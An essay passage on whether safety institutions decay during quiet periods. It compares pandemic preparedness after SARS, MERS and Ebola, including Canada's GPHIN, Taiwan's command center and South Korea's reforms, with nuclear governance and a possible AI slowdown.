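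Governments can prepare to investigate as well as to legislate. Balleisen and colleagues recommend permanent agencies of experts, modeled partly on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. These agencies would identify the causes of a crisis and propose reforms. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, calls this "preparing to learn". A government that set up an AI accident investigator during a quiet period would not have to assemble a commission while the public was demanding someone to blame.

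### Paying people to use the time

Extra time is useful only if someone is paid to use it, and this is the weakest point of the case for quiet periods. Project Impact, a program FEMA started in 1997, is a warning. Its grants helped communities work with local businesses to prepare for disasters, and Birkland thought it was making headway. When an earthquake struck near Olympia, Washington, in early 2001, Seattle suffered relatively little damage, and supporters credited the program.

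The Bush administration ended Project Impact that year, calling it ineffective. Some members of Congress tried and failed to restore $25 million for it. Birkland explains that the program was too new for its supporters to have firm evidence that it worked, that few local leaders fought for it, and that FEMA's director, James Lee Witt, had started it without an order from Congress. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the focus on terrorism crowded out any attempt to replace it.

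People who hope to use a lull well can reply that a modest budget is enough if it is protected. Drafting rules, updating tests and keeping a small expert staff cost little compared with responding to a disaster, and planetary defense, the effort to find and deflect dangerous asteroids, shows that governments can fund such work steadily. But Project Impact was also cheap and was canceled anyway, so a small budget still needs protection. A law requiring the work would help, and politicians are more likely to pass one while they are still worried, so the best time to secure money for a lull is before it begins.

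Even protected money could go to the wrong work. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the objection that safety research may be most useful just before developers build a dangerous system, and of little use long before. This is a serious problem for technical tests, which may not suit a new kind of AI. It matters less for legal powers to inspect companies and staff who can investigate accidents, since governments could use both even if nobody had foreseen the systems involved.

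## The case that these precedents say little about AI

People who fear neglect and people who hope to build institutions in quiet periods both cite the history of other dangers, such as floods, oil spills and unsafe drugs. Skeptics object that AI differs too much from these dangers, and from germs, reactors and asteroids, for their history to be a guide. Writers on AI governance have developed this objection most fully against comparisons with nuclear technology.

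### Objections to the nuclear comparison

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an international AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA inspects civil nuclear sites to check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, answered that nuclear weapons had posed a known and quantifiable danger from early on, whereas many fears about AI were still hypothetical. A bomb also needs special materials, such as plutonium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI is mostly software, which is much harder to contain.

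In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave three reasons for rejecting the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important political use of nuclear technology is in weapons. Second, AI has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium, since smugglers get around controls on advanced chips and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Third, the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) also argued that AI has no equivalent of the sharp line between civil and military nuclear programs.

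Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Many acknowledge that AI also develops faster, that private companies lead it, and that governments do not agree on its dangers as they agreed on the dangers of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. Even that agreement may be partly a legend. According to RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, it is too simple to say that the shock of the bombings convinced world leaders to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

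Most of these objections concern how to stop a technology from spreading. Software is harder to detect than uranium, but that has little bearing on whether a legislature keeps paying its inspectors after the public loses interest. The critics also accept some precedents. Afina and Lewis would rather copy the FDA's approach to approving drugs, and Horowitz and Kahn also recommend the bodies that set standards for aviation and telecommunications. Their objections do not address pandemics or asteroids.

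Hatz replies that the differences between two technologies can make a comparison useful, by showing which policies would fail. Comparisons can also supply warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that developers should not put off AI safety work until powerful systems are near, because secrets would leak, rivals would be close behind and little time would remain. But Hatz accepts that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

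Vermeer (2024) argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that the right precedent depends on what AI turns out to be like. Nuclear governance may be a suitable precedent if AI is very dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor. If AI is dangerous but easily available, genetic engineering may be a closer precedent.

People can also pick a comparison because it supports a policy they already prefer. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* collects 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, electricity and a nuclear weapon, and warns that each draws attention to some policies over others. It cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read a description of crime as a "beast" were more likely to favor law-and-order policies than people who read a description of it as a "virus", though most people in both groups did. The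 phrase "panic-neglect cycle" is also slanted, because "neglect" implies that the danger remains after attention fades, which is a fair assumption for viruses but may not be for AI.

### Neustadt and May's method

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May of Harvard published a method for testing historical comparisons in *Thinking in Time* (1986). According to The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?*, they expected officials to argue from history whatever scholars advised, and wanted them to do it better. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) explains that officials should first list what they know about a situation, what is unclear and what they presume, and then list how it resembles the past event and how it differs. The Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto* includes May's rule of thumb that anyone who cannot name at least three similarities and three differences should consult a historian.

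The method rarely gives a simple yes or no. One of the manifesto's writers used it to compare American and Chinese leaders with the European leaders of 1914, and found seven similarities and seven differences. The comparison raised the writer's estimate of the chance of war, but the writer still thought war unlikely.

AI was still improving fast in December 2026. Most AI safety institutes cannot give orders to companies, and companies largely decide what outside testers see. It is unclear whether a slowdown will come, what would cause it, how long it would last, and how much harm existing systems could do as more people use them.

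Much of the argument rests on assumptions. Leicht assumes that progress would resume after a plateau and that politicians judge the danger by how impressive new systems are. People who want to build institutions in quiet periods assume that skills learned on today's systems would still be useful later, but Leicht doubts this for some safety methods.

AI safety resembles the older cases in at least three ways. Politicians can cut the budgets of safety bodies when priorities change, successful prevention leaves little to show voters, and expert teams are easier to lose than to build. The main differences are that AI can change greatly in a few years, companies hold much of the expertise, and a slowdown is itself evidence about the danger.

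The similarities between AI and these precedents all concern governments and the people who work for them, while the differences mostly concern the danger and who understands it. The precedents are therefore more useful for predicting whether a safety body would lose funding in a quiet period than for judging whether it should lose that funding.

*Reasoning from History* (May, Neustadt and Zelikow, 1996), from their Harvard course, recommends tracing an issue back to its beginning as a better use of history than analogy. For AI, this approach gives particular weight to the AI winters and to what has happened to AI safety institutes since 2023, but neither shows how such an institute fares in an AI slowdown.

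### How each danger behaves in a lull

Whether cutting a safety budget amounts to neglect depends on what the danger does while people are not paying attention.

| Danger | What happens to it during a lull | What a year without a disaster shows |
|---|---|---|
| New pathogen | Viruses keep mutating, so an outbreak stays about as likely | Almost nothing |
| Nuclear reactor | Parts age, so the danger grows unless the owner inspects and replaces them | Little, though minor faults can give warning |
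| Asteroid | The yearly chance of an impact is constant, and astronomers can estimate it by counting asteroids and tracking their orbits | Almost nothing, though telescope surveys show a lot |
| AI | The danger may fall if stronger systems are delayed, hold steady, or rise as existing systems spread | Little about future systems, and more about those already in wide use |

The danger from AI could rise during a slowdown because developers can copy what already exists. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that models spread cheaply once a developer releases their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner suggests making the most of "adaptation buffers", the periods between when a dangerous ability first appears in the most advanced models and when it spreads to cheap ones. If the most advanced models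 stopped improving, cheaper ones could catch up, and the last buffer would end. The danger might then rise for a year or two before falling as people improved their defenses.

A year without a pandemic is weak evidence about the danger of pandemics. The 20th century had three influenza pandemics, in 1918, 1957 and 1968, which is roughly a 3 percent chance per year. Suppose an official thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 3 percent or 6 percent. A year without a pandemic has a probability of 0.97 in the first case and 0.94 in the second, so after such a year the official should put the probability of the lower figure at 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.94), or about 51 percent. Ten such years would raise it only to about 58 percent. A government that cut its defenses after a few quiet years would have almost no new evidence to justify the cut.

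Officials would learn more from an AI slowdown, though mainly about timing. If current methods had reached a technical limit, the most dangerous systems would probably arrive later than expected. If investors had simply lost patience, research might speed up again once money returned. If governments had imposed the slowdown, officials would learn little about what developers could have built. They would not learn in any of these cases how a much stronger system would behave.

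Officials could also misread evidence of a slowdown. The November 2024 news reports described slowing progress, but two years later METR was measuring rapid gains. A government that had cut its AI safety work because of those reports would have been responding to evidence, unlike one that cut disease surveillance after a quiet year, but it would still have been unprepared for those gains.

### Experts who work for AI companies

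The scientists who watch for new viruses and asteroids mostly work for governments, universities and other research bodies, whereas much of the expertise on AI risk is in the companies that build AI. Those companies would probably be the first to know whether a slowdown was real, and they would have reasons not to be fully truthful about it. They might play it down to investors while telling legislators that strict rules were no longer needed. An outside body could not easily check their claims, as METR found when Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence.

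Because many of the experts work at AI companies, it is also harder to predict how a slowdown would affect institutional capacity. Companies that were losing money might cut their safety teams, even if government budgets were protected. But governments could then find it easier to hire the laid-off researchers.

This difference is one of degree, since the owner of a reactor or an oil rig also usually knows more about it than the inspector. So in this respect AI is closer to nuclear safety and offshore drilling than to pandemics or asteroids. But few governments have as much expertise in AI as the American government had in drilling.

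### Successes that nobody remembers

The historical sample is also biased. People remember a failure to prepare because a disaster exposed it, but few historians study programs that quietly prevented disasters. Hatz finds problems in the nuclear literature, including bias in the historical record and the fact that there was only one nuclear age to study.

A made-up example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose 1,000 safety programs go through a lull and 200 of them decay. Disaster then strikes 10 percent of the decayed programs and 1 percent of the sound ones, or 20 and eight programs respectively. A historian who studied only those 28 disasters would find that 71 percent followed decay, even though only 20 percent of all the programs had decayed.

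The precedents that bear most directly on an AI slowdown are pandemic preparedness, nuclear safety, the AI winters, failed warnings and planetary defense, but anyone choosing them already knows how they turned out. COVID-19 drew attention to gaps in pandemic preparedness, as accidents did to gaps in nuclear safety. Failed warnings are included because they failed, while planetary defense biases the selection the other way because it is of interest as an exception to the cycle. Programs that decayed without a disaster are probably missing too, so the record may also leave out some neglect.

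Studies that follow every case through good times and bad, as Gallagher's did with flood insurance, avoid much of this problem.

### What evidence could settle the dispute

Neustadt and May also wanted officials to ask what new evidence would change their minds, which Donato calls "Alexander's Question". The people who expect neglect, those who hope to build in quiet periods, and the skeptics disagree on five questions. The skeptics have a stronger case if the answers depend mainly on the kind of danger, but history is a better guide to AI than they think if similar institutions fare similarly across very different dangers.

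- Does institutional capacity outlast a scare? Better evidence than the number of surviving offices would be how many trained staff and working laboratories countries still had several years after SARS and Ebola, and how well they performed against COVID-19.
- Do safety rules wear away? A rule can stay in force while inspectors stop applying it. Records of inspections, penalties and exemptions in the decades after nuclear accidents would show whether enforcement weakened, though fewer penalties could also mean that reactors had become safer.
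- Do failed forecasts discredit the people who made them? Leicht expects a plateau to damage advocates of strict AI rules. The test is whether governments stopped listening to experts, or stopped paying them, after a disaster they had warned of did not happen.
- Does funding need a disaster? A budget that grew steadily without one would count against people who think that governments pay for safety only out of fear. Near misses and disasters abroad could still have supplied the fear, so the timing of each increase matters.
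- Does an institution's design protect it? The best evidence would come from bodies that went through the same lull with different legal powers and sources of money. If those with a statutory basis lost as many staff as those without one, writing an AI safety institute into law before a slowdown would do little to protect it.

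## Whether the capacity built after SARS and Ebola lasted until COVID-19

The coronavirus disease SARS infected more than 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003, killed 774 of them and then disappeared. Over the following years, frightened governments created agencies, passed laws and stockpiled masks. COVID-19, caused by a related virus, emerged in China in late 2019 and tested how much of that capacity remained.

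Witek and Schwartz (2022), in *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*, describe the theory of "atrophy of vigilance," which holds that safety efforts begin to slacken within a year or two of a disaster and are far into decline within a decade. By this theory, little of the capacity built after SARS should have remained in 2020, 17 years later. Canada had let important parts of its defenses decay, but Taiwan had kept its own in working order.

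### Taiwan's command center

Estimates of SARS deaths in Taiwan range from 37 to 181, depending on which cases are counted. The authorities locked down a Taipei hospital. National and local officials had overlapping powers, and Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare (2020) acknowledges in *The National Health Command Center* that the government had no mechanism for coordinating its agencies.

Legislators dealt with this by amending the Communicable Disease Control Act. The amended law allows the health ministry, with the cabinet's approval, to set up a Central Epidemic Command Center during an outbreak. Its commander directs national agencies, local governments, state-owned companies and private organizations. The government can also requisition private buildings, medicines and equipment if it compensates the owners (Wang 2020).

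The commander's staff have a permanent facility that opened in 2004 or early 2005 (official accounts differ) and holds about 100 people. Taiwan CDC's *NHCC* (2018) describes the agency's work there between outbreaks. Staff met regularly with regional offices and local health authorities, monitored the news, maintained the equipment and ran training and exercises. In 2016 they added an emergency operations center to meet international standards. The government also organized hospitals into a network for treating infectious diseases, paid for it through multiyear plans, and revised it in 2007. The command center operated during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and the hospital network prepared for Ebola in 2014.

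*Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* (Lin, Braund and colleagues, 2020) describes how the government used this system in the first 50 days of COVID-19. On December 31, 2019, the day China reported an unexplained pneumonia to the World Health Organization (WHO), Taiwanese officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan. On January 15 they placed the new disease in a legal category that made reporting compulsory and allowed quarantine. The command center opened on January 20, a day before Taiwan confirmed its first case.

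The center then had travel records added to the national health insurance database, so that doctors could see whether a patient had recently been to China. It also searched the database for people with severe respiratory illness who had tested negative for influenza. The search identified 113 people to test. One of them had COVID-19, and investigators found three more infections in that patient's family. By February 18 Taiwan had confirmed 22 cases, only five of them caught locally.

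Preparation does not explain all of this. In *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis*, the legal scholars Lin, Wu and Wu (2020) point out that Taiwan is excluded from the WHO and distrusts information from China, so its officials had reason to act before the evidence was clear. They also argue that the government sometimes exceeded its powers. For example, no law authorized its decision to publish the names of quarantined people who had made "unnecessary" trips abroad. Strong emergency powers helped Taiwan act early but also made such abuses easier.

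### South Korea's reforms after MERS

South Korea had a more recent lesson from MERS, another coronavirus disease. In May 2015 a businessman returned from Bahrain with the virus and visited three hospitals before anyone suspected he had it. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. According to Kim (2022), in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, five patients infected 153 of the 186, mostly in hospitals.

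Slow testing may have made the outbreak worse. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* reports that the national disease agency did all the tests until May 30, when 17 local government laboratories began testing too. Commercial laboratories and hospitals followed in early June, when the outbreak was near its peak.

After nine parliamentary hearings, the government gave the disease agency more authority and an emergency operations center, which full-time epidemiologists staffed around the clock. New legislation placed disease investigators in the health ministry and 16 local governments. Lawmakers also let investigators override parts of the privacy law to trace people who were or might be infected, using records such as card payments, phone locations and security camera footage.

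The government also created a fast route for approving tests. In an emergency, the disease agency could ask the drug and device regulator to allow test kits that had not gone through normal licensing. This cut the wait from several months to as little as one or two weeks, according to *Experiences and Lessons Learned from COVID-19 Pandemic Management*. Officials first used the procedure for MERS and Zika tests in August 2016, when South Korea had only a few Zika cases, so they had practiced it before they approved a COVID-19 test on February 4, 2020. Within about a month, the country could test 10,000 people a day.

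The United States issued an emergency authorization for a COVID-19 test on the same day, but its testing lagged far behind, partly because the first test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were faulty. Kim also traces the difference to the origins of the two laws. Each country was best prepared for a repeat of its last crisis. Congress created the American procedure in 2004, after someone had mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, and officials developed it mainly to distribute drugs and vaccines after an attack. South Korea designed its procedure, which did not cover vaccines, to find infected people quickly.

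South Korea's reforms were also incomplete. *COVID-19 in South Korea*, written in the spring of 2020, reports that many experts thought the preparations inadequate. The government had not built specialized hospitals for infectious diseases, and the disease agency still belonged to the health ministry. According to *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea*, the country had only 30 disease investigators and raised the number to 100 after COVID-19.

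### How Canada's early-warning network fell silent

SARS killed 44 people in Toronto, and in 2004 Canada founded the Public Health Agency of Canada to prepare for the next outbreak. The agency took over the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), an early-warning system that was already famous. GPHIN's software collects about 7,000 news articles a day and discards half. Analysts, who together read nine languages, review the rest. When they found a serious threat, they could email an alert to almost 1,000 subscribers, more than half of them abroad.

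The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2021), in *Pandemic Preparedness, Surveillance, and Border Control Measures*, found that GPHIN had almost stopped sending these alerts. GPHIN issued between 21 and 61 a year from 2015 to 2018, but only one in 2019 and one in 2020, neither about COVID-19. In 2018 the agency began requiring senior managers to approve each alert, without telling subscribers about the change.

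GPHIN's estimated staffing and spending do not fit well with budget cuts as the explanation. An independent panel published both estimates for every year since 2009 in its final report (Bloodworth, Breton and Gully, 2021).

| Fiscal year | Full-time staff | Spending (millions of Canadian dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 16.4 | 3.1 |
| 2013–14 | 15.1 | 2.6 |
| 2017–18 | 11.5 | 3.1 |
| 2018–19 | 12.3 | 2.5 |
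| 2019–20 | 10.9 | 2.8 |

GPHIN lost a third of its staff over nine years, including two cut under a government savings program in 2012–13. Most of the losses came while analysts were still sending at least 21 alerts a year. The number of alerts collapsed only after the approval rule changed, when GPHIN had about as many people as before the change. An AI safety institute could similarly stop publishing results if it kept its testers but needed a minister's permission to publish.

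Bloodworth and colleagues heard that some senior managers feared foreign readers would mistake alerts for official Canadian positions. Others who oversaw GPHIN could not say what the alerts were for. Institutional memory had evidently faded among the managers, though experienced analysts remained. The agency had also lost people who connected GPHIN to the rest of its work. The post of chief health surveillance officer had been empty since 2017, and nobody replaced GPHIN's technical advisor, who left that year.

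The missing alert probably made little difference to COVID-19. A GPHIN analyst spotted the outbreak in a news article on the evening of December 30, 2019, the same day other monitoring systems detected it, and the panel found no evidence that the network could have caught it sooner. The agency's president and its chief public health officer knew about it by January 1.

Canada's worse failure was in interpreting the warning. Between January and mid-March the agency produced five rapid risk assessments, and the first four rated the virus's impact as low. The assessments used a trial method that was not designed to judge whether a disease might become a pandemic. Officials raised the rating to high on March 16, when Canada already had 401 confirmed cases.

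Other preparations had lapsed too. One of the agency's emergency plans dated from 2013, and it had scheduled the first large exercise of its main national plan for 2020. Witek and Schwartz report that annual spending on leases for emergency stockpile warehouses fell from C$7.7 million in 2010–11 to C$2.5 million in 2019, and that officials disposed of two million expired masks that year after closing one of the warehouses. Some capacity, such as prompt sharing of disease data with the provinces, had never existed. Federal auditors had asked for better sharing in 1999, 2002 and 2008, but between February and June 2020 the agency received only 4 percent of COVID-19 case reports within the agreed 24 hours.

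### American money after anthrax and Ebola

Soon after the 2001 anthrax attacks, the United States began paying states and hospitals to prepare for health emergencies. CDC grants to state and local health departments for laboratories, epidemiologists and planning fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020. A separate program for hospitals shrank from about $515 million in 2004 to about $275 million. After adjusting for inflation, the grants to health departments fell by about half and the hospital program by about 60 percent.

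Both programs survived, which is consistent with Downs's observation that institutions created at the height of public concern usually persist. But both had much less to spend when COVID-19 arrived. They had paid for responses to hurricanes and other emergencies in the meantime, so a lack of disasters does not explain the decline.

Ebola led to another sharp increase in funding. Only two people caught the disease inside the United States in 2014, but Americans in a poll ranked it as the country's third most urgent health problem. That December, Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funds. Most was for fighting the epidemic and protecting Americans, but about $1 billion was for helping other countries detect and contain outbreaks over the next five years.

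In April 2016, while Congress was debating how much to spend on Zika, the Obama administration diverted $510 million of unspent Ebola money to the Zika response. Witek and Schwartz report that funding for global health security halved in 2019, when the five-year commitment ended. The CDC's staff in China shrank from about 47 to 14 under the Trump administration. The administration also dissolved the White House office for pandemic preparedness that President Obama had set up after Ebola.

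American officials were still preparing for a pandemic in 2019. From January to August, they ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated an influenza pandemic. The draft report that October described confusion over who was in charge and what equipment was available. The same problems hampered the response to COVID-19 a few months later. The government also had not replaced the 85 million high-filtration masks it took from the national stockpile in 2009. Witek and Schwartz blame political disorder more than fading memory, because officials knew what to fix but lacked either the money or the authority to do it.

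### The end of PREDICT

The US Agency for International Development began PREDICT in 2009 to look for dangerous animal viruses before they spread to people. Over ten years, the program spent about $200 million, trained thousands of people, strengthened laboratories in Africa and Asia, and found roughly 1,000 new viruses, including more than 100 coronaviruses. Its fieldwork ended in September 2019, about three months before doctors in Wuhan reported the first COVID-19 cases.

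PREDICT belonged to a larger program on emerging pandemic threats. Matthew Burnett, who had worked on the United Nations' part of that program, wrote in Newsday that the funding ran out in 2019 and that many former colleagues had to find other jobs. The American agency had planned PREDICT as two five-year phases and let it expire, so nobody had to publicly decide to cancel it. In April 2020 the agency revived it for six months with about $2 million.

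Another year of PREDICT probably would not have prevented COVID-19. In 2018 the virologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued that cataloging animal viruses could not predict which would cause a pandemic, and that the money would be better spent on monitoring people for new infections. The loss of trained staff and laboratories mattered more, because they could have helped with any outbreak.

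### Vaccines for a disease that had vanished

Researchers had several SARS vaccine candidates within a few years, and some went through small safety trials. But the disease had disappeared, so nobody could test whether the vaccines protected people, and companies had no one to sell them to.

Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist at Baylor College of Medicine, kept working on a SARS vaccine for longer than most researchers. He and his colleagues used a grant from the US National Institutes of Health to develop a candidate from a small part of the protein the virus uses to enter human cells. They chose this part because some earlier vaccines had made lung inflammation worse in animals that later caught SARS. By 2016 they had manufactured a batch for human trials, but they could not find anyone to fund them, and the vaccine stayed in a freezer.

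Hotez told Congress in March 2020 that finished trials would have put scientists in a better position to respond to COVID-19. The trials would have shown whether the vaccine was safe, which could have saved time. No one knows whether it would have protected people against the new virus. The group later adapted its method to make a COVID-19 vaccine called Corbevax, which India authorized in December 2021.

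Other coronavirus research helped sooner. In 2003 scientists identified the molecule on human cells that the SARS virus attaches to, and in early 2020 researchers quickly confirmed that the new virus uses the same one. After MERS emerged, researchers learned how to alter the MERS virus's spike protein so that it keeps the shape the immune system needs to recognize. Moderna and Pfizer used this technique in their COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna's first volunteer received a dose on March 16, 2020, about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

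Published knowledge therefore survived the lull, but a product that needed new funding at every stage did not. This partly answers the objection that safety research done long before a danger arrives is of little use. The work on SARS and MERS helped because COVID-19 was closely related to both, so the precedent is less encouraging for AI safety methods if the next systems work differently from today's.

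### The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility

After Ebola, the World Bank tried to solve a different problem: donors send money too late. Its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which began operating in 2017, offered poor countries a form of insurance. Investors bought $320 million of bonds that paid high interest, but in a severe outbreak they would lose some or all of their money, and the Bank would give it to affected countries. Similar contracts brought the total cover to $425 million. Japan, Germany and the Bank's own fund for the poorest countries paid the premiums.

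For a coronavirus, the insurance could pay out only once at least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak. The disease also had to have killed at least 250 people in eligible countries, including at least 20 in a second country, and cases had to be increasing. These strict conditions made the insurance cheaper, but they also ruled out paying while an outbreak was small, when money could do the most to stop it.

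The insurance never paid out for the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. More than 2,200 people died there, but too few died in any neighboring country to meet the rule for a payout. A smaller cash fund within the facility provided about $61 million instead.

COVID-19 met the conditions for a payout at the end of March 2020, more than two weeks after the WHO had declared a pandemic. The Bank then divided $196 million among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. Critics had long called the facility slow and too complicated. The Bank did not issue new bonds when the first ones matured that July, and it closed the facility in 2021.

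The facility was an improvement because it guaranteed some money for a response without relying on the generosity of frightened donors. But it paid for nothing before an outbreak, so it could not maintain a laboratory or a team of epidemiologists between outbreaks. Think Global Health reports that donors gave about $6.5 billion for pandemic preparedness between 1990 and 2021, less than 1% of health aid.

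### Did preparedness make any difference?

Whether this capacity lasted would matter less if preparedness did not help. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index, a project of the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University, scored 195 countries on their ability to handle outbreaks. The United States ranked first and Britain second, but both then had very high death tolls from COVID-19.

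A 2022 comparison of 177 countries by Thomas Bollyky, Erin Hulland and colleagues also found that standard measures of preparedness, including health care capacity, had no meaningful connection with how countries fared. Countries whose people trusted the government and one another tended to have fewer infections and higher vaccination rates. The researchers estimated that infections worldwide would have been about 13 percent lower if every country had matched Denmark's level of trust in government, and about 40 percent lower if every country had matched its level of trust between people. These estimates assume that trust caused the difference, which a comparison between countries cannot prove.

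Defenders of the scores have replied that the comparison was unfair. Rich countries tend to score well, but they also have older populations, who were much more likely to die of COVID-19, and they record deaths more completely. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths, which include unreported ones, and adjusted for age. They found that countries with higher scores had fewer deaths on average, although the United States still did much worse than expected from its score. Some members of the team had helped create the index, but the adjustments were reasonable.

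The scores may also measure the wrong things, such as whether a country has a warning network rather than whether anyone is allowed to use it. In 2018 a WHO review gave Canada the highest possible marks for disease surveillance and called GPHIN the cornerstone of its early warning. That same year, managers took control of GPHIN's alerts, and the provinces still had no complete agreement on sharing data.

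Trust and capacity are also linked, because well-run institutions can earn trust and can do more once they have it. Taiwan's command center held a press conference at least once a day and took questions from the public, which Lin, Wu and Wu credit with building the trust that strict measures needed. In South Korea, 78 percent of people surveyed in March 2020 agreed that the government should relax human rights protections to contain the virus. The evidence is a strong reason not to measure preparedness by counting plans and offices, but it does not show that preparedness was useless.

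### Why some places kept their capacity

Witek and Schwartz attribute the differences between Canada, the United States and South Korea partly to how recently each had faced an outbreak. South Korea's had come only five years before COVID-19, so people still remembered it and officials had had little time to neglect the reforms. This explanation is plausible, and South Koreans did follow health advice more closely in 2020 than in 2015.

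Taiwan, which is not part of their comparison, is a problem for this explanation. Taiwan and Canada had SARS outbreaks in the same year, yet Taiwan's command center worked in 2020 and Canada's alerts did not. American preparations weakened within five years of the Ebola scare, much sooner than Taiwan's. Ebola had done little harm inside the United States, so an outbreak's severity may matter more than its date. But SARS killed dozens of people in both Taiwan and Canada, so severity does not explain the difference between them.

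Witek and Schwartz also recommend giving watchdog bodies more independence, because politicians in Canada and the United States had weakened theirs. Independence might have protected GPHIN's alerts, but it does not explain the success of Taiwan and South Korea, whose disease agencies both answered to their health ministries in early 2020. A law was not enough either, since the American procedure for emergency tests had a firmer legal basis than South Korea's, which rested on two clauses in a set of regulations.

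The countries differed more clearly in how much they had practiced. Taiwan's officials had trained in their command center and used it in a real pandemic, and South Korea's had tried out their approval procedure on Zika. Canada had not yet held the large exercise of its main national plan when COVID-19 arrived, and it had let its alerts fall out of use. The United States had held a large exercise, but when COVID-19 arrived it still had not fixed the faults it found in that exercise. Officials in Taiwan and South Korea also had clear powers to act on a warning, whereas Canada's officials assessed their early warning with a method that could not identify a pandemic.

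Whether officials keep practicing may depend on how threatened they feel. Taiwan is close to China, has heavy travel and trade with it, and could not count on the WHO for help, so its officials had more reason than Canada's to keep rehearsing. Four places are too few to tell whether good routines kept Taiwan's officials vigilant or whether they kept up the routines because they felt constantly threatened.

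## Whether COVID-19 broke the cycle

SARS and Ebola may have done too little harm in rich countries to change how governments spend money. COVID-19 did far more harm, and the WHO estimates that it caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. If a large enough shock could end the cycle of panic and neglect, this one should have. By 2026, governments had rewritten some of the international rules on outbreaks, but they had raised much less money for preparedness than experts had recommended, and the United States had emptied an office that Congress created because of the pandemic.

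### What governments promised and what they provided

The main new source of international money is the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts and which gives grants to poorer countries for work such as disease surveillance and laboratories. It opened in 2022 with $1.4 billion in pledges, according to Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*. Two years later it sought at least $2 billion more. A pledging event in Brazil brought the new round to $982 million, according to Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*. By March 2026, countries and philanthropies had committed a total of nearly $3 billion, according to the Pandemic Fund (2026). The fund had still not met its second-round target, which would have brought the total to at least $3.4 billion.

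The fund had awarded $1.4 billion in grants by then, and countries had asked for more than six times what it had available. It also counts $11.5 billion as "mobilized", but this includes $4 billion from the recipient countries and $6.1 billion from international partners, who would probably have spent some of that money anyway.

In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that preparedness needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. The Pandemic Fund's commitments averaged about $0.9 billion a year between its launch and March 2026, less than a tenth of that. Donors never meant the fund to fill the whole gap, but no other new source came close to covering the rest. Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues cite an estimate in *Responding to Pandemic Risk* that preventing animal viruses from reaching people would cost $20 billion to $30 billion a year, though they caution that nobody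 knows how well the measures would work.

The United States did not carry out most of its largest plan. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests and other defenses. Congress kept paying for older programs but did not fund the plan. The next year the administration asked for $88 billion over five years, and Congress did not provide that either. Legislators turned down the money before the emergency was over, while COVID-19 was still killing thousands of Americans a month.

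The European Union found money sooner. In September 2021 the European Commission set up the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA), a department that helps develop, buy and stockpile vaccines and drugs, and planned €6 billion for it from 2022 to 2027. This money came from several existing programs, which left HERA exposed to cuts when priorities changed. In February 2024, EU governments took €1 billion from one of those programs, EU4Health, in a budget revision meant mainly to pay for aid to Ukraine. Part of the cut probably fell on health work outside HERA.

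### The White House pandemic office

The first Trump administration was able to dissolve the White House's earlier pandemic office because no law required one. In December 2022 Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The president appoints its director, who must advise the president on pandemics and other biological threats, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*. The Biden administration opened the office in the summer of 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired general, and gave it the work of the White House's COVID-19 and mpox teams, as AHA's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office* (2023) reported.

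NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports that the staff peaked at 15 employees in 2024, while Friedrichs's former deputy, writing for Think Global Health, recalls more than 20 experts. The staff coordinated the federal response to bird flu and mpox and wrote a playbook for future outbreaks.

The second Trump administration inherited six of them in January 2025, and all six had left by the end of June. NOTUS reports that the administration appointed Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, to lead the office. Friedrichs's deputy disputes this, saying Parker worked only for the National Security Council, which advises the president on security. Both say that Parker resigned and that the office was then empty.

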